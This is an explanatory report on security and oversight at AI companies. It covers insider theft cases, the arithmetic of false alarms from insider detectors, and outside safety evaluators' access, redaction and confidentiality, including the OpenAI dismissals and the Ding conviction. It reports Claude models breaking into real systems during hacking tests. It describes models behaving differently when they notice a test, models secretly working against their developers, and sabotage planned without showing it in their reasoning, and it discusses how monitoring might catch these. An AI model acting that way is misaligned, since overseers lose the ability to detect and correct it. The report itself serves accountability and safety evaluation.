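On an employee's last day, the company should close all their accounts, end open sessions, change any shared passwords and collect devices and badges. It also needs to ask about copies in personal accounts, because it can't see those. The employee should leave with a clear written statement of what they must still keep secret. They will still remember sensitive information after they leave, and a researcher is entitled to use general skills in the next job.

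Employees who steal files often take them before anyone knows they are leaving. Ding uploaded Google's files for about a year from May 2022. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that an early count of more than 500 files later rose to over 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During this time a Chinese company offered him the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded another company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

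Many companies review a departing employee's recent downloads. A review of Ding's final month might have caught the last step but would have missed the uploads, which had ended more than six months earlier.

Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions, because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

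On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm.

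Ding's lawyers argued that the government was turning Google's employee rules into criminal law. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes their claim that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The jury still found him guilty of theft. Chhabria called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description helped Ding, but it should worry employers that such a disorganised thief could copy files for a year.

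In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, filed a civil suit against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month a federal judge temporarily restricted his work on generative AI. Such orders are meant to prevent harm while a case continues, and this one did not establish that Li had stolen anything or that OpenAI had received any of the files.

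### Why most alarms are false

Companies can use software to look for malicious insiders. It learns what is normal for each job and flags people whose behavior differs, for instance because they download far more than their colleagues or log in at strange hours. Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag honest people, because malicious insiders are rare.

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom five are stealing information. Its detector catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it flags:

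- 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 insiders
- 0.01 × 4,995 ≈ 50 honest employees

That makes about 54 flags, of which 4.5 (8%) are correct and the rest point to people who have done nothing wrong. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Insiders flagged | Honest staff flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five insiders, 1% of honest staff flagged | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
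| Only one insider | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| Only 0.1% of honest staff flagged | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| The original detector, then a second check that keeps 90% of insiders and 10% of honest staff | 4.05 | 5 | 45% |

These numbers are invented, and a real company doesn't know how many insiders it has or how many its detector misses. A thief who copies only a few files a week may never look unusual. The calculation also covers only one round of checks. If the detector ran every month and its errors were independent, it would flag about 11% of honest staff at least once in a year, or nearly 570 people. In practice it would probably flag fewer people more often, because the people with unusual jobs would keep setting it off.

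A detector can still be useful even if 92% of the employees it flags are innocent. A flagged employee is about 80 times as likely to be an insider as an employee picked at random, and 54 cases are few enough for a company to investigate. But a flag alone doesn't justify treating an employee as guilty. An investigator can start with records the company already holds, such as whether the downloaded files belonged to the employee's project. These records will explain many flags without anyone else learning that the employee was under suspicion. If they don't explain a flag, the investigator can ask the employee. The investigator should read private messages only much later, and only with approval from someone outside the investigation.

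Safety staff are especially likely to set off false alarms. A person who checks several projects for dangerous behaviour reads other teams' documents, copies test results and talks to outside experts. Monitoring software that learns from ordinary engineers' activity is likely to flag this as preparation for a leak. If an investigation suspends the reviewer's access, a project may go ahead without its safety check. The company can reduce this risk by comparing each safety reviewer's activity with that of other safety reviewers, and by appointing a replacement before it suspends anyone.

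### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Alfozan is Saudi and Ding is Chinese, and both cases have encouraged talk of foreign spies in Silicon Valley. Foreign governments can put pressure on their citizens, particularly those with family at home, but that alone may not be a good reason for companies to concentrate on foreign-born staff.

The same arithmetic shows that this would achieve little. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 employees are foreign-born and, purely for the sake of argument, that they are twice as likely as the others to be insiders. About 2.9 of the five insiders would then be foreign-born, or roughly one in every 700 foreign-born employees. A flag on a foreign-born employee would be right 11% of the time, compared with 6% for anyone else, so most flags in both groups would still be wrong. A company that watched only the foreign-born would also miss about two of its five insiders.

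We can't determine from the court cases whether the real ratio is two, one or something else. There are very few cases, and investigators who expect foreign spies may look harder at foreign staff and so catch more offenders among them. Neither man's case is a simple example of espionage. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help China's government, and prosecutors haven't charged Alfozan with spying.

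US law generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin, and singling people out this way would also damage security. Staff who feel under suspicion are less likely to report an approach from their home government, which the company needs to know about. Some will leave, and AI companies depend heavily on researchers born abroad. Access, unexplained copying and undisclosed outside jobs are better grounds for attention, and they would have applied to Ding regardless of his nationality.

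### How closely to watch

The argument for strict monitoring is that a single insider might copy a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or help steal a model that could assist in an attack on the public. Technical controls are weakest against people with standing access, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders. Defence contractors and banks already watch their staff closely. Good logs also protect honest staff, because an engineer accused of theft can use them to show they never opened the stolen file.

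Competition may push companies to monitor staff too little. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. OpenAI says its recent actions show that its security programme is working. Company staff found the recorder within days, which supports this claim to some extent, but the alleged recordings from earlier in September are evidence against it.

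The obvious objection to strict monitoring is privacy. Software that records every message also picks up illnesses, family troubles and attempts to organise a union. These records are themselves sensitive, since a thief could use them to identify employees with debts and grievances. The people who can read them are insiders too, so they need the same controls as engineers with access to model weights, including logs of their searches that someone else reviews.

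Monitoring can also lead staff to avoid the systems it covers. Researchers who think that managers read their messages may move to private chat apps, which the company can't see and which are often less secure. They may also speak less openly about a model's faults. An engineer who suspects that a safety test is misleading usually begins with a tentative message to a colleague. If monitoring makes such messages feel risky, the company will hear about the problem later, if at all.

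The strongest measures therefore make most sense in a few places, such as around restricted code, systems that hold model weights, and rooms where executives discuss secret plans. A company can record everything that happens there and tell staff that it does. Elsewhere, it can watch for large data transfers and stolen accounts without reading what people write. This would miss some insiders, particularly those who carry ideas out in their heads, but reading everyone's messages would miss most of those people too.

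Companies should tell employees what they record, how long they keep the records and who can see them, because employees are more likely to accept monitoring if they know its limits. Someone who loses access because of an alarm should be able to learn why, unless this would ruin an active investigation, and to appeal to a person who didn't make the decision. If the alarm proves false, the company should promptly restore access and clear the employee's record. Otherwise a detector that is usually wrong could end a career, and colleagues who saw this would have good reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes.

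## Giving outside safety evaluators access to confidential material

An AI company can give its own safety reviewers access to a restricted project's records by adding them to a list. Outside evaluators have to negotiate for access to the same records, and then for permission to publish what they find. They are worth this trouble because the company doesn't set their pay or decide their promotions. But giving them access also means that more people who don't answer to the company's managers know its secrets.

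In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more access. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees over their handling of confidential information, some of which they had allegedly given to an outside testing group.

### What an evaluator needs to see

For several years, outsiders mostly tested models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI has arranged such tests since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, the tests covered hacking, deception, planning laboratory experiments and working alone on long tasks. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, an evaluator mainly needs to send it requests and read its answers.

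Other safety claims are harder to test. If a company claims that its monitoring would catch a model that tried to sabotage the company's work, an evaluator can't confirm this by questioning the model. They need a list of the systems the model runs on, to check whether the monitoring covers them all. They also need the alerts, a sample of the activity that raised no alert, and a record of how staff responded to the alerts.

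In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in a test than in normal use.

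One way to deal with this last problem is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Companies often hide the full version from customers to hinder distillation, but they have shown it to some evaluators. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public facts about how it used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could go into the public one.

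Evaluators also need some say in which records they see. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

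On these numbers, if each of the four incidents were a single transcript, an evaluator who received a million random transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of them. An evaluator looking for rare events needs to search the whole collection, or at least choose which parts to search. The fourth incident came to light before METR had read the missing transcripts, simply because Anthropic had to gather them for an outsider.

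Records don't contain everything evaluators need to know. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, argues that evaluators need to interview employees, because employees can point out what the evaluators have overlooked. For example, an engineer may know that a team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing an experiment, even though nobody wrote this down.

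### Why companies hesitate

The material most useful to an evaluator is often among a company's most valuable secrets, such as its training data, maps of its systems and intermediate versions of a model.

An evaluator may also work with several rivals in the same year, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI. Even a scrupulous evaluator can't forget one company's methods while reviewing another's, and might reveal something by asking an unusually well-informed question. People also move between evaluators and AI companies. Mikita Balesni, one of the three people OpenAI dismissed, had been a founding member of Apollo Research. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

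Evaluators are usually small organisations that can't afford a large company's security, so a spy might find it easier to steal an AI company's secrets from them than from the company itself. The company can avoid much of this risk by having evaluators work in its offices and on its computers.

Companies sometimes hesitate to give evaluators access for reasons that have more to do with protecting themselves than protecting their secrets. A critical report can delay a launch or become evidence in an investigation. In late September and early October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission was examining safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena. When a company says a document is too sensitive to share, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting a trade secret or avoiding embarrassment.

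### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three people who worked on safety. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Constantin, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three had allegedly given company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. OpenAI did not name the employees or the group.

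The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni researched monitorability, which is how reliably people can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR.

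Congressman Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand an explanation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, was more cautious because nobody had shown that the shared information concerned a safety incident, and a lawyer she quoted thought whistleblower law probably didn't cover disclosures to a private group.

On 8 October the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives a separate account of each case.

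Korbak's case concerns his work with METR. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and "internal policies were being developed in real time". He says he made every effort to follow the policies as they stood, and that close contact with METR was essential for building trust. In a separate post, he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said he was called to a meeting with the head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

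Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, which required talking to outsiders. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, understood that senior people supported it, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's account is about access within a company, not access for an outside group. She had permission to open an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to fix the problem.

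All three deny giving The Information the material for a September article about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to agree on limits for such designs. They also mention a rumour that someone had shared a memo written for the board. They say OpenAI never raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

Korbak and colleagues end the letter with three requests. They want OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping the auditors. They ask the company to avoid developments that make frontier models harder to monitor. They also want it to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, with clear written rules on how employees may work with external groups.

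The next day, OpenAI said publicly that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

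OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons for any of the three dismissals, what information was involved, who received it, or which rules each person broke. Its statements treated the three people as a group, although their own accounts describe quite different events. OpenAI may have had proper reasons for saying little, since employers rarely discuss individual dismissals and describing what somebody leaked can spread it further. But the company could have shown the details to someone independent of its management, who could then have told the public whether the evidence supported the dismissals.

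The two sides disagree most directly about OpenAI's policies. OpenAI calls them clear, while the letter describes policies still being written during the work with METR. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company may have a clear general ban on sharing technical designs but no procedure yet for an investigator who needs to see one. Korbak could also have been fully authorized to talk to METR and still have told it something he wasn't authorized to share. Emails or written approvals would probably show which of these happened, but neither side has published any.

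Whatever OpenAI's evidence shows, employees who deal with an evaluator every day can't tell from the public statements which conversations would get them fired, so the safest response is to share less. If Wang did report her mistake within minutes, her dismissal may also make colleagues less willing to report theirs.

### The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI went ahead with its plans for outside auditors. On 16 November it announced pilot assessments by four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for the assessments, from scope to publication. Two of the assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, also published many of their own terms.

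| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Specialists in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, using Goodfire's own software |
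| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, with its transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |

Apollo Research will check four claims: training did not reward models for undermining their developers, strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model can plan sabotage without showing it in its reasoning, finding no attempts in the records is weak evidence that there were none.

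METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down.

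Assessors can ask for more access during an assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to agree to reasonable requests, since readers will learn which ones it refused.

**Workspace.** Transluce's staff work on site at OpenAI, which gives them devices, computing power and temporary desks, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can run some of their own tests on the models, and can study raw reasoning and unreleased models without taking copies outside OpenAI's control. Because the company under review runs the computers they use, the assessors may want a clear promise about whether anyone will read their notes.

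**Talking to staff.** Apollo Research can speak freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the assessors can report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions. The rule is sensible because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But it gives the least protection to the most delicate conversations, because an employee who wants to warn an assessor that managers are ignoring a problem would have to do so with the company's knowledge, unless they were already on the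 list.

**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which are usually waits before someone can move between a reviewer and the company it reviewed. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It found a hidden recorder in a conference room, so it has good reason to screen people. But a company could also use screening to keep out a critic, so it would help readers to know whether it had rejected anyone.

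If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and is meant to be independent of management. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee is a useful check on a manager who wants to suppress a finding, but it is still part of OpenAI's structure, and nobody outside that structure can order the company to grant access.

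**Publication.** OpenAI receives Transluce's report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise controls the text, and can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right. Under its agreement, OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

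OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the public reads about them. This was one of seven principles for assessors that it published in September, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Security researchers commonly give software makers the same chance, because a published flaw can help attackers until somebody fixes it. The argument is weaker for findings that attackers can't use, such as evidence that a company's tests are poor. In such cases, a long delay mostly spares the company criticism when it would matter most.

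The strictest publication term covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one but can't publish results about it, so the public will learn only about released models. Yet Apollo Research's main argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks appear before release. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings and has the authority to act on them, but outsiders won't be able to judge whether it acts well.

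### How close this comes to employee-like access

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the first of the September promises. He proposed that every frontier company give evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the officials regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access.

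Transluce says its access in OpenAI's pilot is not comparable to an employee's, although it includes information that outside evaluators have rarely seen. The assessments are also temporary, while both promises were for continuing access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

Critics noticed the difference immediately. Von Arx complained that the scopes were very narrow, and pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had started and thought it had chosen credible partners, but agreed that the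 pilot fell short. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a commitment under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

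Part of the argument is about what "employee-like" access means. When information is shared on a need-to-know basis, an evaluator with an average engineer's access might still miss the work that matters. But an average engineer can also read Slack, question colleagues informally, and look through files on a hunch. The pilot gives assessors some material that few engineers see, but takes away these everyday ways of finding problems. This suits assessors who are testing a claim OpenAI has already given them, but is much less suitable for discovering a problem that nobody at OpenAI has thought to mention.

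In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes its right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. An evaluator with this right can accept narrow access without misleading anyone, as long as readers pay attention to those limits.

Anthropic has gone further with METR in at least one case, giving it a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other non-public data for a review published in November. But a review published in October relied entirely on an internal report that Anthropic had written. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they began that work before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators and didn't have the access the policy describes.

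Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that more access wouldn't solve the main problem. He argues that METR has too few staff and has social ties to Anthropic that would disqualify a financial auditor. Anthropic can also take away any power METR has. Bank supervisors have authority because banks can't dismiss them, so Amodei's comparison with banking fails on this point.

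He is right about authority, and his point also applies to all four assessors at OpenAI. The worry about friendliness is less convincing after METR's autumn reviews, which openly criticized Anthropic's case. Still, a company that disliked such reviews could decline to renew the arrangement. Evaluators know this before they write, and it may influence how they phrase a finding even if nobody mentions it.

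### What redaction does to a finding

In 2026, METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which are the company's written arguments about how dangerous its models are. The review terms differed each time.

| Review | What METR saw | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | The full report and other materials | It summarised what Anthropic had removed from the public version |
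| Automated research, February report (updated review) | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence |
| Misalignment, August report (October) | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic removed nothing from the review, though it could have |
| Automated research, August report (November) | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Anthropic removed evidence, and METR described every removal that was important to its conclusions |

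The first two practices, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, already let readers see where Anthropic's public case differed from its private one. The autumn reviews show how much that can matter.

In October, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

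Confidential material still affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR couldn't show readers the examples, but it could tell them whether the omitted examples were favourable or unfavourable, which is probably the most useful thing to know about evidence they can't see.

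The veto makes the lack of redactions somewhat less reassuring, because a company that can block reviews may let the public see only those it can tolerate. Nothing suggests that Anthropic suppressed a review, and it did allow a critical one to appear. But readers can be more confident that no review was suppressed if the company has no veto or the evaluator can disclose when the company uses one.

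The November work concerned automated research, meaning how much AI is speeding up AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a companion report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research.

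Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for this estimate, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The concern is plausible because a rival might learn which methods to copy from records of how AI speeds up a company's research. If faster AI development is dangerous, the public also has an interest in keeping those methods private. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't independently determine which reason mattered more.

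METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. When an evaluator has this right and reports no important redactions, readers can reasonably assume there were none. Readers can't tell a complete report from one missing its central evidence if the contract forbids the evaluator from mentioning redactions.

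Even when a redaction is disclosed, readers have to trust the evaluator about evidence they can't see. Other researchers can't recalculate METR's estimate or find a mistake in it, and a critic who doubts METR's independence has no reason to accept it. A company could reduce this problem by letting a second evaluator see the redacted evidence and publish only whether it agrees. It could also release a less detailed version, such as a range instead of an exact figure, or a chart without project names. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly refers to one of the models it covers only as "Model 2", so readers can follow the argument without learning what the model is.

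### What to settle before work starts

Much of the trouble over giving outside evaluators access to confidential material comes from decisions left until the middle of the work. An agreement can settle most of them in advance.

Each side should name its contacts and state in writing what they may discuss and approve on their own. A company should name at least two, so that the evaluator knows immediately whom to ask if one leaves. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, METR lost the person who had been handling its technical questions. A second contact also makes the working relationship less likely to depend on one person's judgement about what to share.

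The contacts then need a list of what they can share. The company might allow them to share test results and monitoring records freely, require a security team's approval for system designs, and rule out model weights altogether. The list should be specific enough to apply in the middle of a conversation. A ban on "sensitive information" is too broad, because almost everything an evaluator needs is sensitive. No list can anticipate every request, so the agreement should also name someone to decide unclear cases. It should set a deadline for those decisions, because a two-week wait would use up a third of a six-week pilot.

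A record of approvals protects everyone involved. Suppose an evaluator asks which internal agents run without monitoring. The contact is cleared to share the number of these agents but not the diagram showing where they run. A security manager agrees to show the diagram on a company screen, with the server names hidden. One line in a shared log would record the request, the decision, the person who made it and the date. If somebody later accused the contact of leaking the diagram, the log would show that the company had approved the viewing but not, for example, sending a copy to a friend. Such a record might have settled much of the dispute between OpenAI and Korbak, whichever of them it favoured.

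The parties also have to decide who makes the final decision on redactions. The company knows best what would help a rival, but it also benefits most from removing criticism. It can propose redactions and give a reason for each, limited to agreed grounds such as trade secrets, security and personal privacy. If the evaluator objects, a person neither side controls could read the passage and decide. OpenAI's committee partly fills this role for Transluce. A retired judge or an outside security specialist, bound by the same confidentiality agreement, would be more independent. The agreement should also set a deadline so that the company can't suppress a report by delaying it indefinitely.

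Finally, evaluators need the right to describe the limits on their access, including refused requests, people they couldn't interview and conclusions that depend on redacted evidence. This poses little risk to a company's secrets, since an evaluator can report, for example, that OpenAI refused access to a set of training records without revealing what the records contain. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published a standard called AEF-1 for documenting such conditions, and Transluce will use it in its final report. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare what each company allowed.

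## Raising safety concerns under a duty of confidentiality

Evaluators who work inside a company see only what the company agrees to show them. An employee may know about a danger that the evaluators don't, but has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement that covers it. Whether the employee can safely pass on a warning depends mainly on whom they tell and on whether the company has broken a law.

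### What the agreements forbid

A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to share the company's non-public information. It usually covers nearly everything they learn at work and continues after they leave. If they break it, the company can dismiss them or sue for damages.

Trade secret law applies even to people who haven't signed a confidentiality agreement. In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training recipe is an obvious example. Stealing a trade secret can be a crime, as in Ding's case. The fact that a company skipped a safety test probably isn't a trade secret, since a competitor could do little with it, but a confidentiality agreement would still cover it.

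A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when it is true and based on public information. For example, a former employee who said the work described in the company's published safety report was careless would break the clause without revealing any secret.

Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and later founded METR, pointed out that confidentiality agreements already block any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. She thought informal pressure mattered too, because a company can stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted her in *OpenAI #8*, a June 2024 post collecting statements by current and former AI company staff.

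### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that June. Most of the public details come from Aschenbrenner himself, who told his side on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

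Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he wrote a memo warning that the company needed to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets better against spies, especially Chinese ones. He says he sent the memo to the board after a major security incident, and that human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He also says that OpenAI searched his communications, asked him about his team's loyalty to the company, and, when it fired him, told him that the memo was why he was being fired and not just warned.

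The alleged leak was a document of ideas that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He says he had removed the confidential parts, and that OpenAI objected to only one line, which mentioned planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2027 or 2028. He says that date was already public. According to him, OpenAI also complained that he couldn't remember who had received the document and that he had discussed AI policy with outsiders.

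OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. It also disagreed with his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Without the memo, the warning and the dismissal letter, outsiders can't tell who is right. Each side could be partly right, since a company looking for a reason to dismiss a critic may find a real breach of its rules.

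### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, also left in April 2024. His exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause. He understood from the papers and his correspondence with the company that he would lose his vested equity (the stake he had already earned) if he didn't sign within 60 days. The equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He refused to sign. Aschenbrenner says he refused similar papers, which would have given him equity worth almost $1 million.

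After the news site Vox published the terms in May, OpenAI backed down and began emailing former employees. It released some of them from the clause but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is a weaker promise because an intention can change. Barnes noted that her agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so an email might have no legal effect. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, realised that he was free to criticise the company but still forbidden to reveal that the clause had existed, so he had to ask for permission before he could tell anyone about his release.

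OpenAI also dropped a term from the agreements people signed when they joined, under which they could lose vested equity if the company dismissed them for cause, including for breaking confidentiality. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. But current and former employees could sell their stakes only in sales that the company organised, and in at least two of these, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million. By June 2024 OpenAI was promising both groups the same offers and said it did not expect to change that policy. Former employees with most of their wealth in the company still had a reason to stay on good terms with it.

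### The "Right to Warn" letter

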